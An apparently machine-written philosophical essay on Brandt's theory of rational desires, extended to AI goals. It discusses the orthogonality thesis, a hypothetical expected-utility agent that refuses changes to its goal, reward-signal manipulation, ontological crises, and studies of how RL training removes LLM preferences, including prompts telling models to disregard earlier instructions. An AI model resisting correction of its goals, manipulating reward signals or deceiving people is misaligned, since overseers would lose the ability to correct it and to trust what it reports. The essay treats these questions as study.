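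Sennett argues that Brandt's test has no counterpart to these standards. A person is confronted with objective facts, and the result depends only on how that person's desires react. It doesn't depend on whether they reacted as they should have, given the facts, or on how other people's desires respond to the same facts. Sennett's extreme example is someone so withdrawn in a psychosis that no presentation of the facts has any effect, so all of that person's desires would pass. Brandt could say that his theory is meant for people who function normally, but Sennett thinks that many such people have a few desires that facts wouldn't change either, and that they differ from the psychotic person only in degree.

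Sennett also asks why every desire has to be either rational or irrational. Brandt gives no argument against a third class. Sennett suggests calling a desire irrational if the procedure would alter it, rational if the procedure would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the procedure would have no effect. A taste for pistachio ice cream would then be non-rational, and so would a compulsive eater's craving if no fact could reduce it. This seems better than calling these desires rational.

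The proposal needs some repair, though, because it misclassifies desires that are already well informed. Someone who has worked at sea for twenty years may love it knowing fully what it is like. Under the proposal, that love would be non-rational because more facts would not strengthen it, while a beginner's mild interest would be rational because the facts would increase it. A desire that information has already shaped shouldn't stop counting as rational because there is nothing left to learn. Sennett could compare the sailor's love with what the sailor would have felt if he had never learned about the sea, but this would require knowing how the sailor came to love it.

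Even with three classes, the test would measure only how desires react. Answering the objection about fit requires saying which facts count against which desires. Hubin examines two attempts to find fault with desires for things people want for their own sake. Richard Norman, borrowing an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, says that wanting just a saucer of mud is unintelligible unless the person can say what is desirable about having one. Hubin agrees that such a person would puzzle us, but thinks she would still have a reason to get her saucer of mud. If the complaint is that she can give no further reason for her desire, the same is true of the desire to avoid pain.

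Derek Parfit would say that the man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is making an arbitrary distinction between days. Hubin replies that the distinction isn't arbitrary from the man's own point of view, and that to criticize him from another, one would have to show that reason requires him to adopt it. Hubin adds that even if some things really were worth desiring, a desire for the wrong thing might be better described as mistaken than as irrational, since a false belief isn't irrational when a person holds it on excellent evidence.

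Hubin and Sennett both object that Brandt never says how a desire ought to respond to information. Sennett thinks rationality needs a standard of fit and finds none in Brandt, but Hubin doubts that any such standard exists for intrinsic desires. When Hubin says that a desire should not survive, he has in mind cases like Megamotors, where the desire depends on another desire that it fails to serve.

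Brandt is closer to Hubin on this point. He holds that criticizing a desire can only mean showing what it would be like if evidence and logic had influenced it as much as possible. If there are no standards of fit for desires, he can't be blamed for leaving them out. But then it is less clear why the influence of evidence should improve a desire at all. Evidence improves a belief by making it more likely to be true, but Brandt agrees with Hume that a desire cannot be true.

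Sennett's point about overdetermination makes this harder to answer, because drugs, behavior modification, conditioning and psychoanalysis can change desires just as reflection can. If a desire's changing under reflection shows that desires answer to facts, a behaviorist could equally conclude from the success of conditioning that desires are just conditioned responses. Drugs can also change beliefs, but we can say that they do so by disrupting how people normally form them. Sennett sees no ready argument that reflection doesn't change desires by disrupting how people normally form those.

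Brandt's psychology supplies part of a reply. If Anna acquired her dislike through an association, and reflection works by correcting that association, then reflection continues the same kind of learning with better information rather than disrupting the normal process. This reply works only for desires that fade because an association is corrected, so it doesn't help with the man who loses his appetite for tripe.

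### Why informed desires might have authority

If desires can't be correct or incorrect, it may seem arbitrary to care about the desires people would have under special conditions rather than the ones they have. David Enoch pressed this objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He argued that it makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right and there would be no reason to check them. Similarly, he argued, improving people's information makes sense if their desires are a way of detecting what is independently good, but not if their desires are what make things good.

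Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the information is instead meant to show people what they would be getting. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might clean the person's palate between flavors, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. The tester doesn't need a view about which flavor ought to win, and could run the test without knowing which flavor was which. These precautions give the person an accurate impression of each flavor, and the person's preference then settles which is the favorite.

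Sobel thinks the same applies to full-information theories of a person's good. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without realizing that they are incompatible. Sobel doesn't deny that she wants to marry him, but in a sense her desire isn't for the marriage as it would actually be, because she is wrong about what it would be like. If she still wanted it once she had an accurate impression of it, her desire would be more genuinely for that marriage. He claims only that informed desires respond to what their objects are really like, and that this gives someone who bases a person's good on desire a principled reason to prefer informed desires.

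Hubin offers an alternative without hypothetical desires. On his view, as Sobel describes it, only a person's actual intrinsic desires matter, and information helps in finding out how to satisfy them. The woman may have wanted a happy marriage all along, and her disappointment would be a sign that she never had an intrinsic desire to marry this man. This explains many cases of regret, but it is a less natural account of a desire like Anna's aversion, which is intrinsic by Brandt's test even though it depends on an impression of plumbing she picked up from her father's face.

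Enoch concedes that his objection is much weaker against theories that openly propose to revise how people think about value. Sobel counts Brandt's theory among them, so Brandt may not have needed the defense. But the defense explains why information should improve a desire even though desires cannot be true, which Brandt had not explained.

The explanation also suggests a better rule about which facts to include. If the purpose is to show people what an option would be like for them, the tripe eater needs to know how the meal would taste, but he can leave out the slaughterhouse if he wouldn't be thinking about it at the table. The woman in Hubin's other example needs to know what living with her partner would be like, which doesn't require a record of thoughts she would never hear. Facts about Nazi atrocities can also be left out, because they don't show anyone what dinner would be like.

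The same rule excludes facts that Brandt wanted to include. The man who wants fame would learn what being famous is like, but not that his desire came from childhood neglect, because that fact isn't about being famous. Anna would learn how plumbers spend their days, but not why her parents pulled a face. Of Brandt's four kinds of mistaken desire, the rule would still identify those that rest on a wrong impression of the thing desired. It would not identify a desire that deprivation had exaggerated in someone who knew exactly what he was pursuing.

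One could widen the rule to cover every fact about the object, whether or not it would affect the person's experience. The partner's secret contempt would then count, as many people think it should, but so would the slaughterhouse, since the origin of tripe is a fact about tripe. Sobel refers both to what an option would be like to live and to its "true nature", and the difference matters a good deal for Hubin's cases.

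Sobel's argument is also about what is good for a person. It may show that informed desires are a better guide to this than uninformed ones, but it does not show that people are irrational to have desires they would lose if they knew more. Similarly, someone is not irrational just because they have never tried the ice cream they would like best.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sobel's defense depends on what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of each option. It is doubtful that anyone could have one. Brandt admits, in a passage quoted in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, that even in ordinary choices people cannot get "everything adequately, or even equally, before the mind at the same time". He advises them to do the best they can and accepts that they will fall short of ideal rationality.

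The difficulty is greater for theories that ask which of all her possible lives a fully informed person would prefer. Sobel himself had attacked these theories in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published related criticisms in 1995. If she tried to learn what the lives are like by living them one after another, each life would change how she experienced the next. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. After several, she could no longer find out what another would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

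She might instead lose her memory before each life and recover all the memories at the end. Each first kiss would then feel like her first. But when she compared the lives, she would be remembering the enthusiasms of very different people from a point of view that none of them shared. A nun and a racing driver may each have preferred their own life while living it, and remembering both lives wouldn't be enough for her to know which of them was right.

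Rosati objects that so much information would change a person's character, and with it what they notice in a life and how much it appeals to them. If the fully informed woman has become someone else, it is unclear why her preferences should settle what is good for the woman she was. Sobel's 1994 paper raises the possibility that she would look down on her former self's limited life and think it not worth living.

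Peter Railton, another defender of full-information theories, asks what the informed person would want her uninformed self to want. This deals with some of the odder results. The fully informed woman may have no interest in kissing anyone, but she can still hope that her inexperienced self enjoys it. The tripe eater, put off by what he knows, could still want his ignorant self to have a pleasant dinner. But Railton's version relies on the informed person's goodwill and understanding, so it doesn't remove the worry that she has changed too much to judge well.

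These criticisms are less serious for Brandt's test of a single desire. Anna can find out whether her aversion would survive by getting vivid information about plumbing and about where her dislike came from, and she can absorb that in a few months without becoming a different person. The criticisms are more serious when Brandt uses rational desires to define the best thing to do. If Anna has to choose between plumbing, law and the priesthood, she needs to compare whole ways of life, some of which would change what she cares about. A rough comparison might be enough, since people make such choices tolerably well with much less information. Sobel still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible available, but he says his reply to Enoch doesn't answer these criticisms.

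### If the psychology worked as Brandt hoped

If later research fully vindicated Brandt, it would show that repeated, vivid reflection on the facts removes many learned desires. The effect would be the same in every setting and mood, and it would apply to likings and cravings as well as expectations. Few cravings would then survive reflection on the facts, so Brandt would rarely have to call a ruinous compulsion rational. Anna would get the same answer in her study and in her parents' driveway.

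No experiment on learning could answer Hubin's or Sennett's objection. A more powerful procedure would strengthen Hubin's objection, because it would remove more harmless desires along with the harmful ones, including the desire for tripe and perhaps many people's desire to be married. Sennett's objection about fit would also stand, because evidence that facts reliably change desires would not show that the changes are appropriate.

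Experiments could partly test Velleman's objection. Researchers could give people the same facts in words, pictures and films, in different orders, and see whether their desires ended up the same. If they did, "ideally vivid" would be precise enough for Brandt's purposes. But his psychological theory gives no reason to expect this, since a desire can be easy to change without always changing in the same direction.

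Anna's case remains the best one for Brandt. If she found that her dislike had faded once she could tell plumbing apart from her father's opinion of it, she would have good grounds for thinking that the dislike had misled her, because she would have learned that it was never a response to the work. The tripe eater would learn only how well he tolerates slaughterhouses. Telling these cases apart requires knowing why the desire faded, but Brandt's definition considers only whether it would fade.

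## Whether the test depends on how humans learn

Anna's dislike of plumbing might fade because human brains form and lose associations in a particular way. An agent that learned differently could take in the same facts about plumbers and still dislike plumbing just as much. This possibility matters for some of Brandt's claims but not others.

Brandt defines a rational desire as one that would survive cognitive psychotherapy. This definition applies to any agent that wants things for their own sake and can take in facts. His prediction that certain human desires would not survive is a claim about human psychology. Neither the definition nor the prediction implies that all fully informed agents would want the same things. Such convergence would threaten the orthogonality thesis, but Brandt never claims it would happen.

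### Rational for that person

Under the 1979 definition, which Sennett quotes, a desire is rational "for that person", so Anna's dislike can be irrational while her brother's is rational. Two people could go through the whole procedure, lose every desire that facts can remove, and still want opposite things. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a desire's rationality on this theory as its "contingent psychological survival for a particular agent", where "contingent" means that the desire might not have survived.

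In the second part of his book, Brandt defends a form of utilitarianism. He argues that a perfectly benevolent, rational person would support whatever moral system produced the most happiness after accounting for its drawbacks, such as guilt and lost freedom. His defense would have been stronger if learning the facts made everyone benevolent, but he argues only that benevolence would last in people who have it. Children show sympathy in their second year, which Brandt takes to be too early for them to have learned it, and he thinks a response that appears so early resists extinction.

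In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper calls the claim about the second year controversial. Even if it is right, she points out, the rationality of benevolence still depends on whether a person has benevolent desires and whether the facts would remove them. Benevolence cannot be rational for anyone whose benevolent desires the facts would remove. Brandt concedes that his procedure may fail to make a selfish person benevolent, and Piper adds that it might make a benevolent person selfish. For example, someone who believes that human beings are naturally entitled to happiness might study people closely, give up that belief and start looking after herself.

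Brandt's argument for benevolence relies on human infancy, so it gives no reason to expect benevolence in an agent that was never a child.

### An agent that no fact affects

In Sennett's example, facts have no effect on a psychotic person's desires, so all of those desires pass Brandt's test. Sennett cites the philosopher Norman Daniels, who thought Brandt should have allowed stronger techniques against clearly mistaken desires that reflection cannot change. But someone would first have to determine which desires were clearly mistaken, which is what Brandt's test was supposed to do.

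Decision theory describes an agent that understands the facts perfectly and still never changes its ends, so an agent can fail to respond to the facts even without the psychosis.

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. The function is fixed if nothing the agent learns about the world alters the numbers. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

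EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is what that outcome is worth to the agent, and Σ means adding the results for all outcomes.

Bostrom's agent cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. An accurate count is worth 10 to it, and failing to get one is worth 0. It could use a satellite survey, which will succeed if the camera works. It thinks the camera has a 0.8 chance of working, so the survey is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. Sending people out with sieves has a 0.5 chance of success, so it is worth 5.

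Then a test photograph comes back blurred. Suppose a working camera would take a photograph this blurred 2.5 percent of the time, and a broken one 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives the new chance that the camera works:

(0.8 × 0.025) / (0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1

The survey's value falls from 8 to 1, and the agent orders the sieves. An accurate count is still worth 10.

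The agent has lost its desire for satellite time, just as the investor lost her desire for shares in Megamotors. But no fact can change the 10, because evidence changes only the probabilities in the calculation. If the agent's designer admits choosing sand as a joke, the agent updates its beliefs about the designer but keeps counting. Its desire to count sand therefore passes Brandt's test, and so would any other final goal, including a desire to cause as much pain as possible. If Brandt's definition of "good" applied to this agent, an accurate count of the sand would be good for it.

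Repetition and vividness make no difference to the sand counter. Once it is certain that the photograph was blurred, hearing it again changes none of its probabilities. The order of the facts doesn't matter either, because Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order. Anna's attitude, by contrast, depended on whether she had last thought about the pay or the crawl spaces. Velleman's objection that different ways of representing the same facts could produce different desires doesn't apply to the agent either. Brandt's definition unambiguously classifies everything the agent wants for its own sake as rational.

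### Jeffrey on desirability

Even with a fixed utility function, information can change how much an agent wants something that isn't simply a means to something else. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), assigned desirability to propositions, such as "I become famous", that leave most of the details open. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true:

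des(X) = Σ P(w | X) × des(w)

Each w is a complete way things could turn out. Suppose a man sees only two ways of being famous. In one, strangers admire him and leave him alone, which is worth 10 to him. In the other, they follow him home, which is worth −5. If he thinks the first kind is 80 percent likely, becoming famous is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5), or 7. He then reads about stalkers and lowers that probability to 40 percent, so becoming famous is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5), or 1. His desire for fame has nearly disappeared, but he values each kind of fame as he did before.

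Brandt would ask the man to put the stalkers out of mind and see whether he still wants to be famous. On Jeffrey's account, the desirability of fame is an average that depends on the man's beliefs about what would come with it, so it is unclear what he would be evaluating with the belief about stalkers set aside. Only a completely specified outcome has a value that doesn't depend on such beliefs.

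A fading wish for fame is therefore weak evidence that an end has changed. It would be better evidence if the man now valued the same detailed outcome differently. The students who came to like a photographed face because of the faces shown after it come closer to providing that evidence, since the photograph never changed and they had little reason to expect anything from it.

### Why such an agent would protect its goal

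The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would come to resemble the sand counter. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited, losing resources and gaining nothing it values in return, if it does not behave as if it were maximizing expected utility. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting, but a system that can rewrite itself would look for every weakness and remove those that are easy enough to fix.

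It would also guard its utility function. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion. The altered agent would be content with its new goal, but the original agent judges that future by the goal it has now. Similarly, the sand counter would refuse an offer to make it want to count shells instead. If it accepted, there would be only a 0.05 chance that anyone would ever count the sand, so accepting is worth 0.5 to it, while carrying on with the sieves is worth 5.

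There are exceptions. An agent may discard a rarely used part of its utility function to save storage, or deter attackers by giving itself a genuine desire for revenge and letting them see it. Bostrom adds that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. In all these cases the agent changes its goals to serve goals it already has, whereas Brandt's theory is about ends whose fading serves no other end.

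Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that being rational about means requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This seems right for an agent whose goal simply lapses. It is less persuasive for the sand counter, which has to decide today whether to accept a change that would happen tomorrow. By design, it chooses whatever its present function ranks highest, and that function ranks the change low.

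The sand counter could read everything Brandt recommends without risk to its goal, because information never has negative value to an agent in the standard formal models, as Bostrom notes. An agent with the sand counter's foresight and a human way of learning might refuse to reflect on the facts, like the man who avoids a therapist to protect his ambition. Refusing wouldn't make its goal rational, because Brandt's test depends on what would happen if the agent did reflect.

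### Goals that no longer fit the world

The sand counter can tell an accurate count from an inaccurate one whatever it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers discoveries that would make an agent lose this kind of ability. An agent predicts events using an ontology, a model of what exists and the states those things can be in. Programmers may state the agent's goal in terms of that model. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

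His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function assigns numbers only to arrangements of atoms, so it assigns no number to anything the agent now believes could happen.

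De Blanc works through a smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Most people would say it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that it might possibly stop one place short, since the corridor is longer than it expected.

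De Blanc proposes a rule for translating the goal. The agent matches each state in the new model with a state in the old one, or with a mixture of old states, and gives it the corresponding old value. The matching should allow either model to replace the other for making predictions. For example, if the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the result of a step there and translates the answer back, it should get nearly the same prediction as from the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measured the disagreement using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and had a program search for the matching that minimized it.

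The table shows the best match from ten runs and what two goals become under it. De Blanc considers only one of them, standing at the right end. The last column applies his matching to the other, standing in the second place from the left.

| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
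| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wanted to reach the right end still has that goal. But an agent that cared only about the second place now also cares, half as much, about the place next to it. The discovery has changed what this agent ultimately pursues, even though its utility function was fixed.

Bostrom, who cites de Blanc, describes such an agent as transposing its old goal into the new ontology, which suggests that the goal stays the same. That description fits the right end of the corridor well but the second place less well, because nothing in the original goal determines what the middle of a longer corridor is worth. The value of one half comes from de Blanc's rule, which he calls ad hoc. The rule works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. His program also found several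 different matchings that it could not improve by small adjustments.

Programmers could avoid the crisis if, before switching the agent on, they translated its goal into every model it might adopt. A discovery would then change only the agent's probabilities, as the blurred photograph did. Programmers could also define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, and tell it to maximize a reward signal. De Blanc dislikes this solution because the signal only stands in for what the builders want, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that is told to maximize its recorded number of wins and could raise that number without playing.

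People face ontological crises too. A woman whose final goal is to keep her ancestors' spirits content may stop believing in spirits. Even Hume could call this goal unreasonable, since it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist. She might drop the goal or decide to honor her ancestors' memory instead.

Ontological crises don't depend on conditioning, so through them facts can disturb the goals of agents that learn nothing like humans. But they affect only goals whose terms turn out not to match the world. A better theory might undermine a goal about souls or free will, but no discovery in physics could make an agent unsure what the digits of pi are.

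### Aaronson's argument from education

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues from human history that knowledge tends to improve goals. He reasons that if the orthogonality thesis were a good practical guide, we should educate only people who already share our values and keep everyone else ignorant. But he believes education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he credits it with widening empathy and helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women.

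Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, just as some brilliant people now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals so completely. The paperclip maximizer would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal. He writes, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in contrast to the view that intelligence and goals are at right angles, or fully independent.

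This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which concerns which agents are possible. It is also compatible with a practical version that covers only machines, since someone could think that education improves people but doubt that it would improve a paperclip maximizer. Education may improve people because it builds on concerns they already have. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes Brandt's account of benevolence, in which the sympathy that appears in small children would extend, in a fully rational person, to future generations as much as to the present one. Learning about distant suffering can move someone who already dislikes suffering nearby, but the sand counter would retain the same facts only in case they helped it count sand.

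It is also unclear how much of this moral progress involved a change in people's ultimate goals. Someone whose goal had always been to prevent cruelty might have turned against slavery after learning what happened aboard slave ships, without acquiring a new one. Aaronson's talk of wider empathy suggests that people also came to care about others for whom they had felt nothing, but the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart in the historical record.

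Aaronson also treats the Second World War as a test of the thesis. He argues that the Allies won partly because they were more moral and so attracted smarter people, while Nazi professors were mostly mediocre. But several of the scientists he lists, including Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe, had left Germany because of the Nazi persecution of Jews. That would explain which side they were on even if intelligence and morality were unrelated. Piper's example of a benevolent person who learns to look after herself suggests that knowledge might also make people's goals worse.

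To extend his argument to agents unlike humans, Aaronson would need to show that learning improves the goals of an agent that starts without sympathy, or that the usual ways of building AI provide a substitute for it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he says he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice. In the comments, he says he is still skeptical of strong forms of the orthogonality thesis but does not think the answer is obvious.

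### Reason as a source of ends

Some philosophers think people can revise their ends by recognizing reasons. Parfit (2001) holds that facts provide reasons for wanting things. On this view, the fact that an experience would be agony gives a person a reason to want to avoid it, whether or not learning the fact weakens any association in their brain. Piper thinks Brandt leaves out this kind of thinking. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism* she argues that he confuses conditioning, which works by association, with deliberation. In her view, his test distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

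If reasoning can revise ends, the details of human conditioning might not matter, because a machine or an alien could reason too. This view could support the claim that all informed agents would converge on the same desires, but only under the strong assumptions that there are facts about what is worth wanting, that any sufficiently able reasoner would discover them, and that discovering them would change what the reasoner wants.

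The sand counter is a problem for the assumption that discoveries change what an agent wants. If it reads moral philosophy and correctly concludes that suffering is bad, that belief may help it predict what philosophers will do. But the expected-utility formula has no step where believing something is bad lowers the utility assigned to it. Parfit could say that the sand counter is not fully rational, and Bostrom could agree, since his thesis is only about planning. Refuting that thesis would require showing that an agent with this defect could not plan well, but the sand counter switched easily from satellites to sieves.

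### Systems trained on human text

The sand counter shows that an agent could know everything relevant and keep almost any goal, but the systems people build may be quite different. A language model has no separate list of fixed scores for outcomes, since its knowledge and goals depend on the same weights. Aaronson suggests that future systems may have partial or malleable goals, as people do.

Omohundro expects a sufficiently capable system to turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer, but the pressure to do so may be weaker than he supposes. Bostrom points out that an agent with incoherent probabilities loses little if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or has a policy of never betting. Such an agent may save effort by not correcting them.

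A system's goals may also depend on what its makers built it from. Bostrom thought that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, although the copying could corrupt them. He also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with humanlike values. Unlike a copied brain or a machine with a simple goal written into it, a language model learns from text in which people describe what they wanted, what they found out and what they wanted afterward.

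To predict that text well, a model has to learn how people's desires usually respond to facts, for example that smokers often want to quit after watching a relative die of lung cancer. It might then revise its own goals in a similar way, even if it does not learn through anything like human conditioning. But it might predict these changes in people accurately without revising its own goals, as the sand counter could.

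One participant in *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether there is a natural concept of good that AI systems can learn, used to regard AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability. The program mastered chess by playing against itself. The participant now thinks that language models came to grasp what it means to be good, and stopped merely mirroring human values, somewhere between the ability levels of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

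AlphaZero learned nothing from human writing, so its contrast with language models fits the idea that training on text makes convergence with human values more likely. But developers also fine-tune language models to behave well, which could produce the same behavior even if the models' understanding contributed nothing. To find out whether knowledge alone changes what a model pursues, researchers would have to change its beliefs without rewarding any particular behavior.

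## What further training does to a preference a model already has

Information can reach a trained language model in three ways. Someone can put it in the context, or developers can fine-tune the model on documents that state it. Developers can also train the model's behaviour, by giving it examples of the answers they want or by rewarding some of its own answers more than others.

Training on behaviour works through reward, punishment and example, which resemble the influences Brandt excluded from cognitive psychotherapy. A model could lose a preference this way even if no fact counted against it. The results of such training still matter for his theory, because he expected facts to weaken desires partly by extinction, and models may have nothing like extinction. If behavioural training sometimes hides a preference without removing it, a preference that disappears after a model learns some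 facts may also be only hidden.

### Whether a missing reward weakens a behaviour

An animal's response fades in extinction because an expected outcome doesn't come, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule represents as a negative prediction error. Similarly, a program that learns how much reward to expect from each action lowers its estimate when an action is no longer rewarded, and gradually stops choosing it.

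Developers often train language models with methods that directly adjust the probability of each answer. In proximal policy optimization, a second network called the critic learns to estimate how much reward the model will receive on a given prompt. If the critic estimates a reward of 0.9 and the answer receives 0, the error is −0.9, and training makes that answer less probable.

However, these reductions may not accumulate. Suppose a model gives answer A nine times in ten and answer B the rest of the time, and neither is rewarded any longer. Training then makes whichever answer the model gives less probable, so each B makes A more probable. In the simplest version of the method, the many small decreases in A's probability and the few large increases cancel out on average. A's probability declines steadily only if some other answer receives more reward.

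Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on mathematics, has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score, called its advantage, that compares its reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and becomes more probable, while the others have advantages of about −0.58 and become less probable. If all four earn 0, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the model, even if the same answers earned high rewards before. The same is true if all four earn 1. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 to 45 percent of training batches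 had no usable signal for this reason.

Some developers add a separate penalty for drifting from a reference model, often the model as it was before this training began. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards in a group are equal, only this penalty still influences the model. The penalty could make a behaviour fade only if the reference model showed less of it. If the reference model already had the preference, the penalty would help preserve it.

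Engineers regard groups with equal rewards as wasted computation. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one method that replaces such groups with new samples and others that construct a signal from something besides the rewards. He et al. add invented rewards to the comparison. If they added a single reward of 0.1 to four zeros, the mean would be 0.02 and each real answer would have an advantage of −0.5. A decision made to save computing time can therefore determine whether training penalizes answers when the whole group fails.

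A similar contrast appears in how a model might learn from its context while its weights stay fixed. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) analyses simplified versions of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different parts of a text. Under one rule, a cue and an outcome become linked whenever they occur together. This rule cannot produce extinction, because a trial with the cue but not the outcome leaves the link unchanged. Under a rule that corrects prediction errors, such as Rescorla and Wagner's, the response to the cue fades over such trials. Neither rule brings the response back during a period with only unrelated cues, so even the rule that produces extinction does not reproduce the spontaneous recovery that Pavlov saw in dogs.

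In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce example answers, so there is no reward to withhold. To remove a preference with this kind of training, developers have to supply different answers, which is more like counterconditioning than extinction.

### Training away a political preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how well different kinds of further training remove a preference. They used American opinion surveys and kept only the questions where the majorities of two groups answered on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for people with more and less education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. The researchers reworded half the questions in 25 ways each for training and held back the other half.

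For each pair of groups, the researchers made eleven training mixtures, with one group's answers supplying from 0 to 100 percent of the examples, in steps of 10. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, Llama, Qwen and OLMo, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. Every model began with a supervised round, because it first had to learn to answer with an option number. Some models had only this round. Others then went through direct preference optimization, which makes the chosen answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The rest went through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, or through both methods in either order, which made five training paths.

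An agreement score measured the result:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If a model gives the Democratic majority's answer to 60 questions, the Republican majority's answer to 38 and some other answer to 2, it scores 60/98, or about 0.61. A score of 0.5 means the model gives the two majorities' answers equally often.

Training usually exaggerated any imbalance in the mix of answers. For example, Llama scored 0.72 after supervised training on answers that were 60 percent Democratic. The preference also carried over, though more weakly, to questions the researchers had held back, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers.

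To see whether further training could remove a preference, the researchers made eleven versions of Llama with scores from 0.00 to 0.99 and trained each again on every mixture. A second round of supervised training brought every version to balance, whatever its starting score, when somewhere between 40 and 60 percent of the new examples were Democratic answers. Preference optimization on an evenly split mixture left the versions close to where they had started.

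The table shows what happened to the two most extreme versions, one first trained only on Republican answers and the other only on Democratic ones. The percentages are the share of Democratic answers in the second round, and "balanced" means a score between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Second round | Republican at first | Democratic at first |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Balanced at 50%, Democratic from 60% | Balanced at 50%, Republican up to 40% |
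| Preference optimization | Balanced at 70%, Democratic from 80% | Republican up to 30%, Democratic from 40% |
| GRPO | Republican at every mixture | Balanced up to 20%, Democratic from 30% |

Under GRPO, the first version stayed Republican even when only Democratic answers earned a reward. This may be because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question. The model answered each question eight times, and if all eight answers were Republican, they all earned zero and there were no differences to learn from. Liu and colleagues had also turned off the penalty for drifting, so nothing else influenced the training. Similarly, a person who avoids all dogs never finds out that most of them don't bite. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), which simulates psychiatric disorders in agents that learn by trial and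 error, also predicts that extinction will stall where avoidance maintains a condition, unless something overrides the avoidance.

Additional rounds of training could make a preference even harder to remove. When GRPO followed both supervised training and preference optimization, 4 of the 11 versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo stayed unbalanced whatever mixture was used in the last round. When preference optimization came last instead, the counts were 3, 7 and 0. These versions had already been through two rounds on their original mixture, so some of the resistance may have come from the extra training.

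A more serious weakness in the comparison between methods is that the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was forty times higher for supervised training than for the other two methods. Supervised training may have removed preferences so reliably because it changed the models more. If so, supervised training at a lower rate might also leave much of a preference in place.

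These preferences are also very different from final goals. A model that picks the Republican option in a survey isn't trying to make anything happen, and the researchers did not test whether it would pursue Republican aims given the chance.

### What a model learned first

Two models can have the same agreement score after different training, and Liu and colleagues asked whether they would be equally easy to change. They tried to move 297 versions of Llama toward the group each one agreed with less. In some trials they mentioned the other group's answer in the prompt, sometimes attributing it to most people or to researchers. In others they told the model to disregard earlier instructions and give that answer. They also tried halving the changes the last round of training had made to the weights, and fine-tuning the model on 40 examples of the other group's answers. They measured the flip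 rate, which is the share of a model's answers for its preferred group that switched to the other group's answer.

All the models in the next table preferred Democratic answers after two rounds, but they had different preferences after the first.

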